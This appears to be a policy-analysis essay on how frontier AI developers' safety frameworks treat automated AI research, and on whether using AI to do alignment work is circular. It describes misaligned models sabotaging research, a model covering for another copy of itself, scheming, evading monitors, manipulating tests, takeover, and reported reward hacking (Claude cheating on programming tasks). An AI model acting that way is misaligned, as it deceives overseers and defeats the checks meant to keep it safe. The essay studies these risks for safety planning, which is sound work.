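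This is good advice, but it is one of the recommendations to the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. Its own plan for the same threshold calls for external review and for alignment assessments that test the company's auditing methods. For now, human experts at Anthropic draft each risk report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. Claude's review in the August 2026 report supplemented their work. If AI came to do most of the underlying research, those people would be approving conclusions they could not easily check.

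### A threshold that depends on reliance

AI could do serious damage from inside an organization long before it can replace a research staff. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this, called "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings." A model crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. Together, these must make it plausible that the model could use sabotage to permanently and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic considers what the model could do if something, deliberately or by accident, directed it toward that goal, even if it has no such goal now.

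In the near term the company expects this to apply mainly to AI used heavily inside AI companies.

Two parts of the definition, reliance and access, are the developer's choices. Anthropic can therefore move closer to the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more work. Suppose Anthropic has Claude read its development records in place of people. Claude would then have access to everything in the records, and people would rely on it to report problems. If Claude had bad goals, it could stay silent about sabotage by another copy of itself, which it had no opportunity to do when people read the records.

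Crossing the threshold in this way would not necessarily make the company less safe, because the people might have missed more than Claude does. Anthropic could also limit the added danger by giving the monitor read-only access, using a weaker model that is less capable of subterfuge, or having people recheck part of its work. A developer can also retreat from this threshold by relying on AI less, which would not work for a threshold based purely on ability. Retreating becomes harder as the company comes to depend on AI for its ordinary work.

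At this threshold, Anthropic plans only to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk in its risk reports. It recommends that every developer go further and make a strong argument that its AI will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument can be simple and rest largely on what models cannot do. Later it will probably need access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continually but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

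The August 2026 report seems to be partway along this path. In it, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop most of the harm from narrower kinds. As models improve, the argument that they lack the ability will weaken, and the case will have to rest more on monitoring, much of which is automated. If AI does that monitoring, Anthropic will depend more on AI to show that its use of AI is safe.

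People can escape this loop if they have evidence of how well the monitors work that does not come from the models themselves. Otherwise each new layer of AI oversight needs its own justification. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, at least offers a way to track the problem. The company proposes to measure how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. If AI did a growing share of the research and oversight did not improve, that would be a sign that reliance on AI was growing faster than the safeguards.

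### Reasons for staying at the frontier

Anthropic could avoid much of this by not building the most capable models. Amodei, its chief executive, explains why it builds them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it, and that a careful company can change how the others behave. When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it and tell the employers they turned down, who then take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a race to the top. He adds that AI systems directed at the right goals are likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

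Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

These are reasons for having frontier models, but they do not show that AI has to automate the research that produces them. Anthropic has a commercial reason to automate that research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's October filing for its stock market listing as making "closing the loop," or recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Pachocki made a similar argument for OpenAI. Both companies would be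 automating research even if alignment needed no help from AI, so the safety benefits cannot fully explain the plan.

Amodei has become more worried about how fast capabilities are growing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on developers to slow that growth so that work on preventing harm could keep up. At the end of November, Anthropic took a first step on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

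In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If self-improvement ran through six more generations of Claude, which he regards as optimistic, the waits would add only twelve weeks in total.

The two-week wait applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic can use a new model for alignment research or monitoring immediately. This head start is the closest Anthropic's current rules come to putting safety research before capabilities research. But it is short, and it comes when Anthropic has had the least time to find out whether the new model is trustworthy. If the model were misaligned, safety research and monitoring would be among the worst places to use it first.

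## Do Google DeepMind and other developers face the same conflict?

Google DeepMind faces a milder version of the conflict, mainly in oversight. Its researchers expect people to need AI's help to judge what very capable systems do. When those systems do AI research, the AI helping to judge them must understand AI research too, and Google DeepMind treats the ability to automate that research as dangerous. Most other developers with published frameworks avoid the conflict, but half of all the frameworks avoid it only because they leave this ability off their lists of dangerous capabilities.

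### Two critical levels for AI research

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes protective measures. Version 3.1, dated April 17, has two such levels for machine learning research.

A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially," whereas OpenAI's late sign of a Critical model is a fivefold speedup and Anthropic's pace test is a doubling. Under this definition, Google DeepMind can confirm that a model has reached the level only after the acceleration has happened. It sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical level to get some warning. It may also use data on the speed of its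 own research, which it considers fair evidence because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. But for weapons or cyberattacks, it assumes that outsiders may try harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities.

To reach Google DeepMind's higher automation level, a model must be able to do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Under Anthropic's replacement test, the AI can cost about five times as much as the people it replaces. A model that could do everything a research team does at three times the cost might therefore meet Anthropic's test but not reach Google DeepMind's level, even though it would be just as able to sabotage the work as a cheaper model.

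Google DeepMind recommends a security standard for each level, based on a scale from the research organization RAND that runs from weak protection to strong. For the acceleration level, it recommends security level 3, which may include measures to stop any one person from getting access to a model alone. The company worries that a thief could use a stolen model to build more powerful ones, leaving society less time to adapt. But it doesn't recommend stronger security because it expects the acceleration to come from several models built into a research organization's way of working, which a thief would not get by stealing one model. For the automation level, it recommends security level 4, including further isolation of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), even if this substantially hinders innovation. It thinks theft at this level could be catastrophic if nobody could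 defend against AI that was rapidly improving itself.

Google DeepMind does not strictly promise to meet either standard. It can accept weaker security that it judges adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. If every developer used that comparison, they could all settle on the same inadequate protection. The company partly recognizes this problem, since it insists that the whole field must adopt level 4.

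### What has to happen before the model is used

Security is the only condition that Google DeepMind attaches to further development of a model at either level. The other conditions apply before the company releases the model outside Google or puts it to a high-risk use inside. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had extended its reviews to large internal uses because models this good at research would probably become part of the process that develops and deploys AI, where they could do harm without being released.

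The framework's two examples of high-risk internal use are automating machine learning research and building internal security infrastructure. The second is a defensive task, but Google DeepMind would still have to clear a model at either level before using it for that work, just as it would for research. This requirement has no exemption for safety work, and probably shouldn't, because a misaligned model could do a lot of damage to security systems it had helped to write.

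To clear a model, staff first develop safeguards, such as limits on what the model can access, monitoring, audits and alignment training. They then test whether outsiders or the model itself could get around them, and estimate the remaining risk. At a critical level they must add a safety case. An internal body, which the framework does not identify, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team, criticizes the company for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also calls for firmer commitments on when outside experts get involved.

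Google DeepMind's rules conflict less with safety research than OpenAI's halt at the Critical level does. With adequate security, the company could keep training a model at the automation level, including to improve its alignment. The drawback is that protection against misalignment comes later, when the company wants to use the model.

The framework requires Google DeepMind to formally assess a new model against the critical levels at only one point, before its first release outside Google. The company says it manages risk throughout development and may test more often if progress is fast. But a model could spend months doing research inside Google before that release, and the framework requires a safety case only if someone has found that the model reached a critical level.

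### An earlier level for stealth

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to find and use relevant facts about the setting where the model is running. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control."

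In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require stealth and situational awareness at the level of the best humans, which the model lacked. That argument stops working as models get better at both. The tracked level is meant to detect this improvement before a model can take over much of the research.

At this level the company must periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal uses. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It can also accept the risk on the ground that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous. The company does not have to meet any particular security level.

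The GovAI analysis welcomes the earlier warning but calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached this level. The complaint is fair, because "cannot rule out" depends on how hard the testers look and how much evidence they want. Two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The level matters for safety plans because an AI overseer needs some of the same knowledge. Google DeepMind comes closer than OpenAI to flagging an ability that good overseers need, because OpenAI has no threshold for undermining safeguards. Neither company flags skill at oversight itself.

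### Where the Gemini models stand

Version 3.1 still seems to be in force. Google DeepMind lists it as the newest version and used the tracked levels in its latest detailed assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026).

The company found no significant acceleration of end-to-end AI research with Argon, but AI was beginning to automate some parts of the research, with people still involved. By the definitions above, these findings suggest that Argon is below both critical levels for research. They also fit what OpenAI reported about its own coding agents.

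On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, by the Google executive Kavukcuoglu (2026), introduced a model that replaced Argon as Google's strongest and emphasized the new model's abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Research consists largely of long tasks, so a finding about Argon is weak evidence about Carbon. The framework calls for a fresh assessment when a new version improves enough to undermine the earlier judgment that the model's risks were acceptable.

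### How amplified oversight works

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the technical plan of Google DeepMind's researchers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The researchers found it plausible that developers would build very powerful systems by 2030. Because there might be little time, they focused on safety measures that developers could easily add to their existing training methods and put in place quickly if necessary.

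Google DeepMind assumed that people alone could not supervise AI systems that might know more than any person and work much faster. It proposes amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work of AI.

Suppose a model proposes a large change to the code that trains its successor, and no engineer has time to understand all of it. A second model, which may be a copy of the first, looks for faults in the change. It points to a particular line and explains what would go wrong, because a bare verdict would not help the engineer much. The first model can reply. In the version called debate, the two models argue until they disagree only about something small enough for the engineer to check, such as whether a certain safety test ever runs. The engineer then decides which model is right. The company can use that decision to reject the change, or to train the first model by rewarding work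 that holds up under criticism.

The method relies on the hope that people can judge an argument about an answer more easily than they can find the answer, and that false claims are harder to defend than to expose. If both are true, people's judgment could improve along with the models, because better models would also be better critics.

The overseeing model must understand the work about as well as the model that produced it, or it will miss faults that the first model can detect. Using a copy of the same model is one way to ensure comparable understanding. The overseer must also be able to explain a fault in terms that a person can check, which is a separate skill, since an expert can be right and still be unable to convince a layperson. It must also report the faults it finds instead of hiding them to protect another copy of itself, which depends more on trustworthiness than on ability.

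The research skill an overseer needs depends on what it is checking. A fairly weak model could notice that somebody had deleted a test. Judging whether a new training method would teach a model to deceive its developers takes much more skill, perhaps as much as inventing the method. Amplified oversight of advanced AI research may therefore need an overseer with the same research ability that the framework flags.

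The 2025 paper also assumes that acceleration is plausible. AI could automate research and so produce more and better AI, in a loop that could keep getting faster. People would then have very little time to notice new problems, so AI might have to take on more of the safety work. But building an AI safety researcher is not the main aim of the approach, although developers could adapt it for that purpose.

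### Where the framework and the plan meet

Google DeepMind's framework lists safeguards for models that are good at research, and a footnote there refers readers to the 2025 paper for more. The company could therefore rely on amplified oversight, among other methods, in a safety case for a model at the automation level.

The company depends on AI oversight in the strongest of the senses used earlier, since it assumes that human oversight will not be enough for sufficiently powerful systems. It depends less on automated safety research, which its plan needs only if progress speeds up a great deal. But that need would then come from the same acceleration that the framework flags.

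The plan would be circular if only a model at the automation level could oversee another one well enough to satisfy the safety case. Google DeepMind has two ways around this. It could use an older model below the threshold as the overseer and give it more time and computing power, which might work if the two models were not too far apart in capability. Or it could have the new model criticize its own outputs during training, which counts as development and so would not require a safety case yet. This would follow the rules, but some of the evidence for trusting the new model would come from that model before anyone had cleared it.

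The company's conflict is therefore real but limited. None of its rules would stop it from making a dangerous model safer, and much of its plan uses methods that already work with current models. But it has not specified which model may act as the overseer at each threshold, or what tests that model must pass first.

### Developers that list the capability

The Magic, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks, which are among the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, also treat AI research automation as a danger.

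The conflict is very clear at Magic, a startup that builds coding models. Magic has described automating research and code generation as the most promising path to safe AGI, partly because it expects this to solve alignment more reliably than people could alone. But its framework lists AI research as one of four threats, along with cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that copy themselves and acquire resources. Magic committed to developing detailed tests for these dangers before deploying frontier coding models. It also has conditions for halting development, which are appropriate for a company whose product is close to the dangerous capability.

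Microsoft puts AI research under "advanced autonomy" and rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Amazon has a separate threshold for automated AI research and promises "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses it. Unlike OpenAI, neither company seems to have made automated safety research a public goal, so neither appears to face the same conflict.

METR found conditions for halting development in Microsoft's framework, but only conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's. Halting deployment may be enough for a model that helps build bioweapons, but a model that automates research can do damage inside the company without being released.

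### Developers that do not list it

The other six frameworks, from Meta, xAI, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no separate entry for AI research automation. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and G42's covered much the same risks. Cohere's and NVIDIA's focused on risks in particular fields, including unlawful discrimination.

xAI and Naver came closer, because they listed loss of control. That covers part of the danger from automated research, namely AI that acts against its developers. It doesn't obviously cover progress that is too fast for safety work to keep up with. xAI had not added a category for AI research by April 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists malicious use and loss of control as its two areas of risk, along with tests of dangerous abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

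These six developers' frameworks set no threshold for using AI to automate safety research, so doing it can't contradict them. That omission may be reasonable for a developer whose models are far from being able to do such research, but for one near the frontier it is worse than a conflict. OpenAI's plan conflicts with a written rule that outsiders can point to, while a frontier developer with no such rule could automate its research just as fast without having to explain itself.

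The table compares the developers. The rows from Magic down are based on METR's comparison and describe the position as of December 2025, except that xAI's entry also uses its April 2026 card.

| Developer | Flagged research capability | Safety use of it | Required response | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster AI progress; full automation of teams that improve AI | Overseeing advanced AI; safety research if progress speeds up | Security level 3 or 4, or other security judged adequate; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Partly: it needs capable overseers, but can keep developing a model to make it safer |
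| OpenAI | Self-improvement | An automated researcher that also works on alignment | At Critical, a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic | AI that replaces its researchers or doubles the pace of progress | Monitoring, testing and investigating AI | Planned safeguards and public reports; stricter measures are only recommendations | Yes, though few firm rules stand in the plan's way |
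| Magic | AI research | Automated research to help solve alignment | Tests before deploying frontier coding models; conditions for halting development | Yes |
| Microsoft | AI research, as part of advanced autonomy | No prominent public plan | Safeguards that depend on the level of risk; conditions for halting development and deployment | Apparently not: no plan relies on the capability |
| Amazon | Automated AI research | No prominent public plan | "Appropriate safeguards"; conditions for halting deployment | Apparently not, for the same reason as Microsoft |
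| xAI, Naver | None, though both list loss of control | Would meet no threshold for research | None specific to research | No, because they do not list the capability |
| Meta, G42, Cohere, NVIDIA | None | Would meet no threshold for research | None specific to research | No, because they do not list the capability |

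## Is it a contradiction to need the capability one warns against?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic all plan to use capabilities that their own frameworks treat as dangerous. This is not a contradiction in itself, just as it is not one for surgeons to warn about anesthetics and still use them. A developer contradicts itself only if it has promised to have certain safeguards before it has a capability, but needs that capability to get them.

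### The charge

Critics can base the charge of contradiction on developers' own statements. A developer warns that AI able to automate research would be dangerous without strong safeguards, admits that it does not know how to build some of them, and expects that same AI to work out how. If all of this is true, the developer has to build the dangerous system to learn how to make it safe, and the system will run without adequate safeguards while it works on the problem.

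Kahn similarly reads Pachocki's essay as answering the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI, and finds it somewhat contradictory that Pachocki also wants developers to slow down. But the passage Kahn quotes is about defending against other AI. That argument resembles an arms race more than circular reasoning, because the danger comes from models other than the defender's own. Pachocki comes closer to circular reasoning when he says that a theory of how models generalize will probably have to wait for more powerful AI. Developers would want that theory before they trusted more powerful AI.

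The objection is older than the essay. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, which discusses OpenAI's Superalignment team, calls it a chicken-and-egg problem because developers need some form of alignment before they can safely build an AI alignment researcher, but may need that researcher to solve alignment. According to *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, OpenAI had already acknowledged part of this problem in its plan, which said that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned." Introducing an interview with Ajeya Cotra, the podcast 80,000 Hours (2026) attributed this approach to every major AI company and said it "sounds circular, almost satirical."

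### How a developer can answer

A capability threshold sets a condition for proceeding rather than an outright ban. Pachocki writes that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety." On that view, a developer can consistently want both stronger AI and a slower pace, because it will build the stronger AI when the evidence of safety is good enough and wait when it isn't. This does not show that the developer can meet the condition, which would be impossible if getting the evidence required the stronger AI first.

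Another answer is that the same ability can be used for both harm and defense. Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and works at METR, points out that cars made drive-by shootings possible but police use them too, and that computers made hacking possible but also help people detect it. She thinks AI will be a harder case because there may be a year or less between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence that nobody can control. She also worries that companies won't redirect enough AI labor to safety in that time. When she recorded the interview in October 2025, no company had promised a specific share of its AI labor.

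Dual use can also count against the plan. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* considers it very unlikely that anyone will build an assistant that helps with alignment research but not with AI research in general. It expects unaligned AI to be much easier to build than aligned AI, so a general assistant could lead to the danger before it leads to the solution. Jan Leike anticipated this worry in March 2022. He expected AI to automate machine learning research anyway, in which case building an AI for alignment research would not change the overall pace. That may mean alignment researchers are not to blame for the danger, but it does not show that the outcome would be safe. A developer could build a general research system and use it only for alignment, but this would require tight security and the discipline to turn down a faster route to better products.

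The best answer is that weaker AI can help align stronger AI in steps. In *Alignment MVP*, Leike proposed that people need not solve the whole problem themselves and could instead aim for a minimal viable product, a system just good enough at alignment research to help find better solutions. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* compares this to starting a car. The pistons must move to compress the fuel, and the fuel must burn to move the pistons, so a small electric motor turns the engine until combustion takes over. Today's alignment methods would be the starter motor. People would use them to align a fairly weak research assistant, which would then help improve the methods for a slightly stronger one.

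AI can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to nearly the alignment score of the released model. But using an AI researcher to align superintelligence only makes sense if the researcher is easier to align than superintelligence, because otherwise the developer has two hard problems to solve instead of one.

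### An ordering test

Whether a developer can work in steps depends on which of two capability levels AI reaches first. Let S be the level at which AI can do the safety work needed to produce safeguards for the next threshold. Let D be the level at which AI becomes dangerous without new safeguards. The numbers below are made up, and higher numbers mean more capable AI.

Suppose a model becomes useful for safety work at a capability level of 40 and dangerous at 60. The developer trains a model to 40, which its existing safeguards can handle, and uses it to help develop the safeguards needed at 60. The developer can stop at 50 if this work is going slowly, and cross 60 once it has built and tested the new safeguards. The developer has used the kind of capability that its framework flags, but less of it than would be dangerous.

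Now suppose S is 70 and D is still 60. A model at 59 is as capable as the existing safeguards allow, but it can't do the work. The developer would have to train a model to 70, and it would be dangerous from 60 upward, before the new safeguards exist. Stopping at 59 gives people more time, but not the AI help that the plan relies on. Relying on AI forces the developer to cross the threshold without the new safeguards only if S is at least as high as D. If both were 60, the model would become useful and dangerous at the same moment.

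Developers can change both numbers. D rises whenever people build a safeguard without AI's help. If people could design containment and monitoring that kept models safe up to 75, a developer with S at 70 would no longer have to reach it unprotected. S falls if researchers find ways to split the work into smaller tasks or get more out of the models they have.

S also differs between safety jobs. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which tests ideas by experiment, from conceptual research, which relies almost entirely on thinking hard. He expects developers to have more trouble automating conceptual research because its results are harder to evaluate. If S were 40 for empirical research and 70 for conceptual research, and the safeguards needed both, the developer would have to use 70 in the test. Carlsmith hopes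 that automating empirical research would make conceptual research easier to automate, which amounts to lowering the 70.

Passing the test does not guarantee enough time to build the new safeguards. If capability rose by two points a month, a developer with S at 40 and D at 60 would have ten months between the two. If the safeguards took two years to build, the developer would have to slow down or stop before reaching D, though it would have useful AI in the meantime.

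A single scale also hides how uneven AI's abilities are. Cotra worries that AI may become very good at AI research while remaining bad at everything else, including safety research. People might then have six months of warning but no useful AI labor during that time.

### When dependence is circular

A safety plan has circular dependence at a capability threshold when the safeguards required there do not yet exist and only AI that has already crossed the threshold can produce them. It is not enough that weaker AI cannot produce them, because people might be able to. If people can, the developer can wait for them to build the safeguards before crossing the threshold.

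If people could build the safeguards on their own in fifteen years but the developer intends to cross the threshold in two, the plan is circular only because of its schedule, and a long enough pause would fix it. If people could never build them, a pause would not help, and the developer would have to cross without safeguards or not cross at all. Pachocki's missing theory of generalization is at most a scheduling problem.

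Many plans use AI models to help secure later ones. This is harmless if the developer checks each step with methods it already trusts. Suppose model A designs a monitor for the more capable model B. Researchers hide examples of sabotage in a set of records and count how many the monitor finds. Because they planted the sabotage themselves, they can score the monitor without relying on A. If the monitor does well enough, they can use B under the monitor's supervision and have B help with the safeguards for its successor.

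The loop is harmful if the new system has to vouch for itself. Suppose B designs its own monitor, and neither people nor A can understand or test it well enough to judge whether it works. A deceptive B with a bad monitor would tell researchers that the monitor works, just as an honest B with a good one would, so B's answer should not change anyone's mind.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stepwise plan as a sequence of agents. Agent N and human researchers gather evidence on whether Agent N+1 is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the evidence is good enough, Agent N+1 joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2, so no agent has to assess itself. The plan requires that the initial agent is not scheming, and its backers hope that each agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before.

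This sequence can still come to resemble the harmful kind of loop. The agents may share training data and methods, so Agent N may miss faults it shares with Agent N+1. Alignment mistakes may also be harder to recover from than a failed engine start. A driver can try again, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone discovers the mistake.

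Small risks add up over many steps. In a discussion of the post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, one commenter supposed that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step. If the steps are independent, it has about an 82% chance of surviving ten of them and slightly less than a 50% chance of surviving 35. These figures are only an illustration, since the steps may not be independent and later agents could correct earlier errors, but they show why a developer needs to know how many steps its plan has.

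People can keep the loop harmless by checking more of the work themselves, but this limits how much AI can speed up the research. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* gives the example of a paper that would take a person 100 hours to write and one hour to evaluate. Even if AI wrote such papers instantly, research could go only about 100 times faster. Leike has spoken of AI doing thousands of years of work every week, and even one thousand years a week would be a 52,000-fold speedup. People couldn't check every paper at that speed, so AI would have to do nearly all the checking.

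### Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety"

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* makes the fullest case for relying on AI. The title refers to any strategy that makes central use of future AI labor to deal with the alignment problem, without assuming that people must first make radical progress on it. His most important example is automated alignment research, but he also includes AI that forecasts risks, strengthens cybersecurity, or helps rival developers agree to slow down and check that the others are complying.

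His argument starts from two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that is safe so far to get better at making AI safe, assessing its risks and holding back its development. If only the capabilities loop benefits from fast, plentiful AI labor, human safety researchers will probably fall behind unless something restrains development. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back.

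Carlsmith calls the most promising stretch of development the "sweet spot," where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken against it. In the ordering test, this stretch lies above S and below D. If developers can slow down for only a limited time, he thinks the sweet spot may be the best place to do it. An earlier pause would yield mostly human research, and a later one would mean working with AI that could take over.

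He makes this point only tentatively, because earlier restraint might give developers practice and so make later restraint easier. He also admits that the sweet spot may be too narrow to use or may not exist. He calls what lies beyond it the "spicy zone," where AI could disempower humanity and people have to rely on AI choosing not to.

Carlsmith's D is higher than the one in some frameworks. He is concerned with AI taking over, while OpenAI's framework also counts very fast AI research as a danger. He expects that AI in the sweet spot could drive rapid progress in capabilities if developers used it for that. A model could therefore be in his sweet spot and past OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. On the made-up scale, S might be 50, with D at 60 for takeover but only 45 for fast AI research. The developer could reduce the danger from fast research by keeping the model away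 from capabilities work, but a model with superhuman research ability would still be Critical under OpenAI's framework.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that S is far above D for takeover. He expects that AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. It would eventually need to, to align its own successors. This is plausible, but S and D could still be almost equal, and an AI that can do the research may choose to sabotage it.

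He also argues that building such an expert-level AI researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the researcher. So if people could solve alignment on their own, they could also solve it by building this researcher first. The argument does not show that either approach is possible. If neither is, he suggests never building superintelligence, or first finding ways to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating their brains on computers.

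### The view that such AI is already too dangerous

Some critics think AI can't become capable enough to do the needed safety work before it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the stepwise plan has an "ordering error" because developers must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively.

Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a similar view against Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). He argued that AI that does better alignment research than people is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, regardless of how the AI does it. He compared asking for a system weak enough to be safe but able to save the world to asking for "nonwet water."

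Yudkowsky suspected that optimists were using "AI helping with alignment" in several senses at once. It could mean a very smart AI handing over something like a textbook from the future, which would solve the problem but come from a lethal system. It could also mean help with literature reviews, which would be safe but far too weak, or new training tricks for translating a neural network's internal workings into human language, which he expected to be insufficient. Anyone who thinks of the textbook when judging whether the help is enough, and of the literature review when judging whether it is safe, will conclude that S is below D, even though neither example is both sufficient and safe.

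Shah replied that he meant the training tricks, and that the real disagreement was about something else. He thought many measures could raise the level of intelligence at which AI would cause extinction, even if they did not solve alignment. For example, a system that only writes plans for people to carry out would need to make them so complicated that nobody noticed they led to extinction. In the terms used here, he saw a non-trivial chance that people could raise D past S. He also expected AI to improve gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

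In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that merely human-level AI could not solve alignment, and that AI smarter than humanity's geniuses would be too dangerous to build before someone had solved it. In the online supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they add that people could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or honest ones from traps. This affects the ordering test too, because a model at 40 that found a correct solution would be of little use if it also produced a hundred wrong ones and nobody could tell which was correct.

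*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* answers that no AI genius is necessary. It argues that developers need agents, perhaps thousands working together, that they can trust with research projects that would take a person a year. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable one. A commenter objected that being able to trust agents this much would itself nearly solve alignment, and that Claude was still cheating on one-hour programming tasks. The commenter also warned against confusing systems that are not yet dangerous with systems that are aligned. This is a serious objection to the plan's starting point, because an AI that behaves well only because it is weak has no alignment to pass on to its successors.

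The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a solution that would hold for superintelligence, and S for that could well be very high. A framework requires only safeguards that are good enough at its next threshold. A developer could therefore pass the ordering test at its next threshold and fail it at a later one.

### The premises

The table sets out what each argument needs. Most of the premises are empirical, though testing some of them safely would be difficult.

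| Argument | What must be true | Empirical? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan contradicts the framework | The framework requires safeguards before the capability; only AI that has the capability can produce them | The requirement is a matter of reading the framework; who can produce the safeguards is empirical |
| A threshold is only a condition | The developer can meet the condition before it crosses | Yes |
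| The same ability serves both ends | AI helps safety work enough to keep up with capabilities; developers assign it enough of that work | The first is empirical; the second is the developers' choice |
| Weaker AI can align stronger AI in steps | The first AI is trustworthy; the steps are small; the checks catch serious faults before they do harm | Yes, though how much risk is acceptable at each step is a value judgment |
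| AI for AI safety | A usable sweet spot exists, or people can trust AI beyond it; they can get good safety work out of the AI and recognize it | Yes |
| AI that can solve alignment is too dangerous to build unaligned | Useful help requires AI that could take over; people cannot align or contain that AI beforehand | Yes, once it is clear what counts as useful help |

The sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Carlsmith puts a heavy burden on anyone who would rely only on human research and restraint, because he doubts that the world can hold back AI for long and does not want it to give up its most powerful tool. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* puts the burden on the companies, because they intend to use an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty that they do not expect to solve themselves. On this view, that makes it a bad plan even without a specific argument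 that it will fail.

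## Can AI do useful safety research before it dangerously speeds up AI development?

AI agents can already do useful safety research when a computer can score the results. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 did so in April 2026, and Anthropic had judged that model to be below its old threshold for automating AI research. This is encouraging evidence that, for this kind of work, useful help can come before a dangerous speedup. The evidence is much weaker for research that nobody knows how to score. AI may also speed up capability research more than safety research, in which case safety work would fall further behind even if useful help arrives in time.

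### Research that a computer can score

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, or training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude agents. The main task was to train a small model to tell which of two chatbot answers was better, with an even smaller model as its teacher.

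The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed, from 0 if the student does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a score of 0.23 means the method's student is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

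Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the agents put in far more hours than two people could in a week. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting their methods to that test.

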